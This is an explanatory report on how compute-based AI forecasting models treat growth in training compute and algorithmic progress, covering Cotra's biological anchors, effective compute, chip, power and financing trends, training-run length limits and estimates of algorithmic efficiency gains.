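# Compute and Algorithmic-Progress Assumptions in AI Forecasting Models: Scenarios and Trends

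## What a compute-based AI forecast takes in and what it produces

Compute-based forecasting uses the amount of computing power, or compute, that goes into building artificial intelligence (AI) systems to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much compute the target ability would take, how fast developers are increasing the compute they use, and how fast better algorithms are reducing the amount needed. The model compares these year by year and produces a date or a spread of probabilities over dates. Researchers have used such models to estimate when AI might match human professionals and how long the step from useful AI to human-level AI might take. The results depend heavily on the two rates, and nobody knows how long either will hold.

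### Why forecasters count computing power

Developers make modern AI systems by training them. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), describes training as a massive amount of trial and error, in which a neural network produces a guess, the training program compares it with the right answer and adjusts the network's internal connections, and the cycle repeats millions of times. Bigger networks and harder tasks need more arithmetic, which costs more money. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023, roughly ten thousand times as much.

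In *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives three reasons to use compute as a yardstick. Compute has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms. Several methods that now work well existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive. Experiments on scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance, had also found fairly regular returns to larger training runs.

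Forecasters can also extrapolate from past growth in compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split forecasting into how much compute will exist and what that compute will be able to do. They considered the first easier to forecast because the supply of compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer.

Even so, the choice of measure is an assumption. Karnofsky notes that a developer who could pay for all the necessary operations would still have to hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters. If that last step proves prohibitively hard, a forecast based only on compute will give too early a date.

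### Algorithms, experiments and effective compute

Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the requirement halves. One simple measure it uses is the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error on text, which algorithmic progress cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the compute saved at a fixed capability and as the capability gained at a fixed training budget. Compute-based forecasts mostly use the fixed-capability version because it lets them count better algorithms and bigger computers in the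 same unit.

That conversion gives effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, measured against a reference year:

effective compute(t) = training compute(t) × software efficiency(t), with software efficiency = 1 in the reference year.

Tom Davidson built his 2023 report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, around the identity that effective compute equals raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research, or of the economy, to far exceeding human ability. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes effective compute as the raw computation that developers would have needed for the same performance if algorithms had never improved.

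Because the two factors multiply, their yearly multipliers multiply too, and their growth rates add once one takes logarithms. Davidson divides training compute further, into dollars spent on a training run and FLOP per dollar, so that in his version

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent),

where g is a growth rate in logarithms. A forecaster can then study each term separately and add up the results.

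Adding the terms is valid only if they are separable, and there is evidence that they partly depend on each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If that estimate is right, very little of the algorithmic progress that forecasters now treat as a separate trend would have occurred had training runs stayed small.

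Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that they must run experiments to develop and validate new ideas, and that some innovations require training large models. Experiment compute is the computing power a developer spends on research experiments, as opposed to training released models or serving users. It isn't a term in the identity above, but affects it later through software efficiency. For this reason, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use separate symbols for training compute, experiment compute and the algorithmic multiplier in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

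### The simplest case: Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra asked when a project could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

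The model combines a compute requirement, algorithms that steadily lower it, and training runs that steadily grow. The requirement is the most speculative part. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and used the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough. There is no single way to estimate how much compute "trained" the brain, so she weighted six hypotheses, called the biological anchors.

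| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
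| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The "horizon" is roughly the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. Cotra called horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the model, and in the table, moving from short to long horizons raises the requirement a hundred-thousandfold.

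She based the other two parts on rates of change. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a cap that varied by anchor. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

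The calculation that joins the parts is short. Write R for the requirement under 2020 algorithms, C(t) for the training compute a project can afford in year t, and A(t) for software efficiency relative to 2020. The model reaches its target in the first year in which

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R.

Since R is a probability distribution, the chance of transformative AI by year t is the share of R at or below effective compute, C(t) × A(t). This chance rises as effective compute grows past successive anchors.

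Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's forecast gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the method had. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the headline results as a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2036. The forecast is now out of date, because Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022 and algorithms then improved much faster than she had assumed.

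The structure of Cotra's model has held up better than the date it forecast, partly because it builds in so few fixed assumptions. One early commenter on Cotra's post compared it to a climate model rather than a line drawn through past temperatures, and noted that even someone who thinks data is the real constraint can use it. That person would raise the compute requirement and set its rate of decline to match the likely improvement in data gathering.

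Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, rejected the framework. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts that he expected a change in method that nobody could sensibly express as a multiplier on compute, much as airplanes could not be built in 1900 but could be in 1920. The disagreement is about whether any amount of compute would have been enough with 2020's ideas. If so, later ideas can be treated as reducing that amount. If not, R has no finite value and the forecast can't be calculated. Cotra's 10% reserve leaves some room for very high requirements, but far less than Yudkowsky would want.

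### A worked example

Suppose that today's largest training run falls short of some target by six orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of one million. Let training compute grow 4x a year and let algorithms improve 3x a year, which are the rates Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. The time to close the gap is its size in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year:

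6 ÷ (log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 3) = 6 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 5.6 years.

If growth in training compute falls to 2x a year while algorithms stay at 3x, effective compute grows 6x a year, or about 0.78 orders of magnitude. The wait to cross six orders of magnitude becomes 6 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 7.7 years. Davidson does the same division in the toy version of his takeoff model, where crossing four orders of magnitude at about half an order of magnitude a year takes eight years.

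The rate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3x to 60x a year. The example uses 3x, the lowest of these, and doubling it to 6x would shorten the 5.6 years to about 4.3.

Fast growth in effective compute also makes a forecast less sensitive to how much compute transformative AI requires. Cotra's central estimates of that requirement run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. Effective compute growing 12x a year crosses that range in about twelve years, while at the slower rates Cotra used it takes many decades. A forecaster who doubts that 12x growth will continue therefore needs a more precise estimate of the requirement than one who is confident it will.

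### Quantities fed in and quantities calculated

Cotra's growth rates were exogenous inputs, meaning that the forecaster sets them and the model's results cannot change them. Algorithms in her model improve on schedule whether or not AI has begun to help with research. According to Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), his first major change to Cotra's approach was to make progress in algorithms and hardware endogenous, so that the model calculates it in response to its other results. He replaced the steady rates with equations from growth economics that turn research spending into progress. His second major change was to let AI systems do part of that research before they can do all of it.

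Many models take some quantities as inputs and calculate others. Whitfill and colleagues assume a path for compute and calculate algorithmic progress from experiment compute. In their model, after a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency becomes a fixed proportion of the growth rate of experiment compute.

To apply this to the worked example, suppose that experiment compute grows in step with training compute, and that 4x annual growth in compute sustains 3x annual growth in algorithms. If compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, its logarithmic growth rate halves. The logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress halves too, which takes it from 3x to about 1.7x a year. Effective compute then grows only about 3.5x a year, and the gap of six orders of magnitude takes eleven years to close. The earlier figure of 7.7 years depended on an unstated assumption that algorithms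 would keep improving 3x a year after compute growth slowed. The gap would close sooner if AI sped up the research.

### Trends, scenarios, baselines and conditional forecasts

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a measured past growth rate. The rate comes from data, but the period of growth those data describe may be ending. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts that compute, labour and data will not keep growing at the same rates forever, with a significant chance of a slowdown in the near future as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy.

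A scenario is a coherent set of assumptions about the future that a forecaster works through without claiming that it will happen. Governments use scenarios to plan under uncertainty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four AI scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off.

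A conditional forecast predicts what happens if a stated condition holds. Whitfill and colleagues made one by using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending in their model to predict what AI systems would then be able to do. A forecaster can be quite sure of a conditional forecast without knowing whether the condition will hold.

The baseline is the path a model follows when the user changes nothing. It can come from a trend or a scenario, and most readers see only the date it produces.

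For the worked example, a trend-driven model would take the rates of 4x and 3x from the historical record, extrapolate both, and give an estimate of about 5.6 years. Its uncertainty would come mostly from how precisely researchers had measured those rates.

A scenario-driven model would run 4x and 2x as separate cases, each with a reason, such as continued investment for 4x and a shortage of power or capital for 2x. It would report both 5.6 years and 7.7 years, without probabilities unless the forecaster added them.

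## How future compute growth is projected

The worked example used 4x a year as the past trend in training compute and 2x a year as a possible slowdown. To defend either number, a forecaster has to choose what to measure and over which years, then decide how the growth will continue. The quantities they could measure grow at quite different rates, so these choices can move a forecast by years.

### What forecasters measure

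The longest record covers the training compute of published models. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Few figures exist for the leading developers' closed models after early 2025, so it is hard to tell from this record whether the trend has held since.

Chips and spending are easier to track. Researchers add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the conversion divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Companies rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch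 AI often estimates computing power from electrical power or spending, sampling a range of plausible values at each uncertain step. OpenAI, for example, disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

The rates in this table come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and from its separate datasets on models, chips, companies and data centres.

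| Series | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to 2026 | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | up to 2026 | 3x |
| OpenAI's total compute | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4x |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024 to 2026 | 3.3x (doubles every 7 months) |
| World stock of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3x |
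| New capacity added worldwide each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x (doubles every 9 months) |
| Stock of Nvidia chips only | since 2019 | 2.3x |

The gaps compound. Over four years a quantity that grows 4x a year increases 256-fold, and one that grows 2.5x a year increases 39-fold.

Some projections differ because they start from different quantities, such as power or spending. A company's compute grows faster than either because chips improve. OpenAI, for example, tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. A forecaster who starts from spending also has to make an assumption about compute prices, which don't always fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the usual yearly improvement in chips at about 30% more compute per dollar, but notes that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early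 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much.

A company's total compute also mixes different uses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and the other half for serving users. Its compute for training and experiments therefore grew more slowly than the total, so using the 4x growth in OpenAI's total compute as the input to a capability model overstates that input.

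The world stock of compute and the yearly additions to it can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, so that year's additions were about twice the opening stock. If additions then grow 2.5x a year, the stock grows about 2.7x in the next year and 2.6x in the year after, and its growth settles towards 2.5x. Extending the 3.3x trend in the stock therefore assumes that growth in additions will speed up again.

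Estimates of compute growth depend on the years they cover because growth was unusually fast in 2023. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly 6x that year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth has averaged about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's 3.3x estimate for the world stock starts in 2022, so it includes the surge. Its 2.3x estimate for Nvidia chips starts in 2019 and leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips. Some evidence suggests that additions have slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

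### World stock and company share

A company can increase its compute because the world has more chips or because it gets a larger fraction of them:

company compute = world stock × company's share.

As with effective compute, forecasters multiply the yearly growth factors of the stock and the share. They find it useful to separate the two because different evidence applies to each. Factory output and chip designs limit the stock, while the share depends on which companies can raise money and win customers.

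The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated growth in the world's stock of AI compute from two components. One was chip efficiency, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do per unit of area, which Dean expected to keep growing at its historical rate of 1.35x a year. He checked this against Nvidia's plans. He expected the standard chip three years later to be about six times as powerful as the H100 but 2.4 times as large, making it about 2.5x as efficient, which is growth of 1.35x a year.

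The other component was the total area of chips that factories could produce. Dean expected this to be limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. He thought suppliers would double their raw capacity for both each year, but he divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, leaving about 1.65x a year.

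Multiplying 1.35x by 1.65x gives growth of about 2.25x a year, which would raise the stock from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean also projected that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute would grow 1.5x a year, from 5–10% to 15–20%, as investors concentrated their money. Together, these rates imply that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, or roughly 40-fold by the end of 2027.

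A further step divides the company's compute among uses such as training runs and research experiments. In Dean's projection, the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training runs in 2025 and 20% in late 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 5% to 35%. Between the 2025 average and the last quarter of 2027, the company's total compute grows 15-fold, but compute for training runs grows only 7.5-fold and experiment compute grows about a hundredfold. Dean called this allocation a best guess. He regarded his projections of the compute stock and the company's share of it as better informed and largely independent of the *AI 2027* story. The allocation depends on that story, since a company would shift this much compute to experiments only if AI were doing much of the research.

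### Why a company's share has to stop rising

Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX, together used only 20% to 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Its median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for xAI, or about 3.5 million in total. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

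Even counting the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably under half. The rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller AI developers and other uses.

That leaves room for the leaders to outgrow the industry for a while. If a group of companies has a share s and its share multiplies by r each year, it reaches 100% after

ln(1/s) ÷ ln(r) years.

Epoch AI works through a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. If the world stock grows only 2.5x a year, the rate at which additions to it have grown recently, their share grows 1.6x a year and reaches 100% in less than three and a half years. Dean's projection that a single company's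 share grows 1.5x a year would also reach 100% within a few years. He projected a 20% share for the end of 2027, and four more years at that rate would give one company every AI chip in the world.

Other companies will want chips too, so the leading companies' share of the world's compute is capped well below 100%. Once they near that limit, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

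A slowdown of this kind would be gradual. Suppose spending on new chips stops growing after a year in which the stock of compute tripled, while compute per dollar keeps rising 1.35x a year. If companies retire no old chips, the stock still grows 1.9x in the next year, 1.6x in the year after and 1.5x in the third, because each year's purchases add to a stock that is still fairly small. Growth would take many years to fall to 1.35x, the rate of chip improvement.

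### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow before companies ran out of chips or money. Larger projects take longer to finish, and investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for a much larger one. Edelman and Ho estimated the delay at each scale from the part that takes the longest.

| What holds up the project | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
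|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about six months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Across the table, each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of delay. Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which they estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Accumulated delays from successive rounds of investment push the date to about 2035, which lowers average growth over the decade from 2.2x to about 1.5x a year.

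Edelman and Ho listed several reasons why the effect might be smaller. The true delay per tenfold increase could be about half their estimate. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one or two years, and a government determined to move fast could pay to shorten other steps. The argument also concerns a company's whole stock of compute, and Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep growing their training runs 5x a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that stock.

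Construction has not slowed so far. Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, at the short end of Edelman and Ho's range for very large sites. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, which is faster growth than Edelman and Ho's 2.2x. The largest data centre held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026.

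Announced plans suggest a slight slowdown in that last series. The largest site planned for January 2028 on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while a seven-month doubling time would give about 5 million by then. Companies may still announce or speed up other sites, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown. New chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, and companies are only now approaching the level of spending that would require new factories.

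### How long a training run can last

Training compute has grown faster than the hardware behind it partly because developers have trained for longer. They can't do this indefinitely, since a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that runs were unlikely to last more than 14 or 15 months.

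The calculation behind the limit is short. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can choose how long the run lasts, T years. A longer run does more arithmetic, in proportion to T. It also starts earlier, with chips and algorithms that are worse by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the combined logarithmic growth rate of algorithms and hardware price-performance. Effective compute on the finishing date is proportional to

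T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best run lasts 0.71 years. That is the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports from its more recent growth rates. It also found that training times have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

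Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the date later, using a one-year cap on training runs. It fits one line to the training compute of frontier models since 2020, which grew 4.8x a year, and another to the compute the same hardware would have delivered in a full year, which grew 3.2x a year. The lines meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. With a three-year cap, the date would move to 2031.

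The gap between May 2027 and March 2029 comes mostly from the choice of cap on run length. The nine-month cap is better justified, but it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which a forecaster may be assuming separately in the same model. If algorithms improve 6x a year, the same formula gives an optimal run length of under six months. A forecast that assumes both very fast algorithmic progress and steadily lengthening training runs is therefore probably inconsistent.

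Once the limit is reached, growth in training compute falls from 4.8x towards 3.2x a year unless developers add hardware faster. They can build larger sites or spread a training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In either case, growth again depends on the company's share of the world's hardware stock.

### Chips and power

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, as Dean had assumed, but production of the processors themselves did not. Dean estimated that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI chip production could therefore grow for several years by taking capacity from other products, without waiting for new factories.

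That spare capacity runs out. Dean expected AI to need up to about 40% of those lines by 2027, after which growth in chip output would fall from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, the world stock of compute would then grow about 1.7x a year. If the leading company's share also stopped rising, its growth would drop from 3.4x a year to 1.7x. The assumptions behind *AI 2027* therefore imply a slowdown just after the period the forecast covers.

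Power could also limit compute growth. Dean projects that AI data centres will draw about 60 GW worldwide by the end of 2027, including 50 GW in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. That is a small share, but each site needs its power in one place. Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year, which would take the largest to 9 GW in 2030. The record for power capacity at a single site has grown faster recently, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

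User demand may matter before either limit does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4x a year, while the number of tokens (word fragments) that models read and write is growing about 10x a year. The estimates are rough, and more efficient models can close some of the gap. But a company short of capacity might serve paying customers first, and its compute for training and experiments would then grow more slowly than its total compute.

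### Whether money runs out first

Many people expect financing to limit compute growth before supply does, because the industry's spending is so large. The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and by 2026 this spending took up most of their operating profits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion projected in February. If the trend continues, they will spend about $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

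AI developers have much less cash than that and have to borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Later disclosures show nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

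About $34.5 billion of debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders wanted 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Some of the difference reflects the order in which lenders would be repaid.

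A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to absorb some of the losses if the rent payments stop. The partners in the chip financing hope to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 GW of AI computing by 2028.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The Anthropic case weakens one premise of the lead-time argument, because lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped and before the sites were running. It is less informative about spending ten times as large. Most of the debt was attractive because Broadcom and Google backed it, and past some total their backing would no longer reassure lenders. The case also comes from a good year for Anthropic, whose revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

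### Nesov's conditional slowdown

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, written in spring 2025, treats investment as the deciding factor in compute growth. It forecasts that training compute cannot keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

Nesov measured the largest training systems rather than a company's whole stock of chips. The system used for GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100s. The largest in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in raw computing power from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year.

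Better price-performance accounts for about 1.4x of the growth in compute, and rising cost accounts for most of the rest. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion and the Abilene site $22–28 billion, an increase of about 2.35x a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but thought nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds.

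If spending per training system stops rising, growth drops to 1.4x a year and comes only from better price-performance. Nesov expected computing power to rise about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until around 2050. Growth falls more sharply here than in the earlier example of a stock of chips with flat spending, because a single new training system doesn't include chips bought in earlier years.

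A reply to the post disputed the 1.4x growth rate. It used the same factors as Dean, with chip output growing 1.3x a year, chips improving 1.2x a year and the company's share staying constant, which gives 1.56x a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. The disagreement was partly about Nvidia's profit margins, which might shrink when spending stalls, making chips cheaper. Nesov answered that this would save at most about three years.

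Both versions describe a slowdown that happens only if funding falls short, and evidence since 2025 makes that look less likely by 2028. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. A $140 billion training system in 2028 now looks affordable compared with capital spending of over $1 trillion in 2027. A $770 billion system in 2030 would be harder to fund, since it would cost as much as the hyperscalers' entire projected capital spending for 2026. If AI earns enough to pay for such a system, compute growth will be limited instead by chip output and the leading companies' share of those chips.

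## How the rate of algorithmic progress is measured and set

Forecasters disagree more about the rate of algorithmic progress than about compute growth. Most projections of compute growth fall between 1.4x and 4x a year, while estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 2.5x to 60x. Much of the wider range exists because researchers use the same term for different measurements, so a forecaster needs to know what a rate describes before using it in a model.

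### Measuring a rate at a fixed level of capability

To measure algorithmic progress directly, a researcher picks a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and finds the training compute of every model that reached it. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than any earlier one, since these show how the requirement fell, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms are improving about 3.2x a year at that level. The rate differs between capability levels, so the researcher has to combine the results.

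With only two models, the fit reduces to a formula. If the requirement falls from F₁ to F₂ in T years,

yearly rate = (F₁ ÷ F₂)^(1/T).

Aaron Scher, who made one of the highest estimates in December 2025, checked it against two models in Alibaba's Qwen series. He estimated the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B by multiplying its 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by its 18 trillion training tokens and by six operations per parameter per token, then adding 10% for later training. That gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much, which works out to about 47x a year.

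The usual historical estimate is far lower. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3x a year, or by half every seven or eight months. They measured pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An earlier study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x. Many models start from 3x because the two fields give similar rates. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of these gains to many small changes and only a minor part to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

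### Why later estimates are higher

The 3x figure doesn't include improvements in post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers refine the model with human feedback and practice problems. Later researchers have tried to include these improvements by measuring performance on useful tasks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with a single capability scale built from many tests. It relates a model's score C to its training compute F by

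C = k × log₁₀ F + b,

where k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Its researchers estimate k from families of models that share methods and differ mainly in size, then solve for b in other models. If b rises by Δb points a year, algorithms are doing the work of Δb ÷ k orders of magnitude of extra compute.

The result is very sensitive to k. If b rises eight points a year and ten times more compute adds ten points, algorithms contribute 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, or 6.3x. If ten times more compute adds only five points, they contribute 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or 40x. The paper's central estimate is about 6x a year, and its value of k comes from just twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama series.

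The paper's appendix also applies the direct method, which gives results from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The researchers trusted these figures less because they had few data points. Scher thought twelve Llama models were no better a basis for an estimate, and that the direct method was easier to understand. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025.

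Scher could fit a rate of algorithmic progress at twelve score levels. The rates ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x. A weighted average of the logarithmic rates, using weights he chose himself, came to 57x, which he rounded to 60x. The median is a safer summary because the average depends heavily on the 30,000x rate, which comes from one score level whose data cover less than seven months of 2025. Dropping that level alone cuts the average to about 25x. Scher's own overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

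One commenter thought the method was unreliable but still expected the compute needed to match a leading Chinese model of September 2025 to fall about 13-fold within a year. The disagreement was about how far the rate exceeded 3x.

Some of the gap between 3x and 16x is real progress in post-training, and some arises because newer models use more compute when they answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which improves their scores without adding much to their training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, produced about 60 million tokens on the tests behind the index, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. It took one-eleventh as much compute to train, but Scher put the cost of running those tests at about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. He argued that running costs are too small to matter for many dangerous uses, but they do matter for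 ordinary work at large scale.

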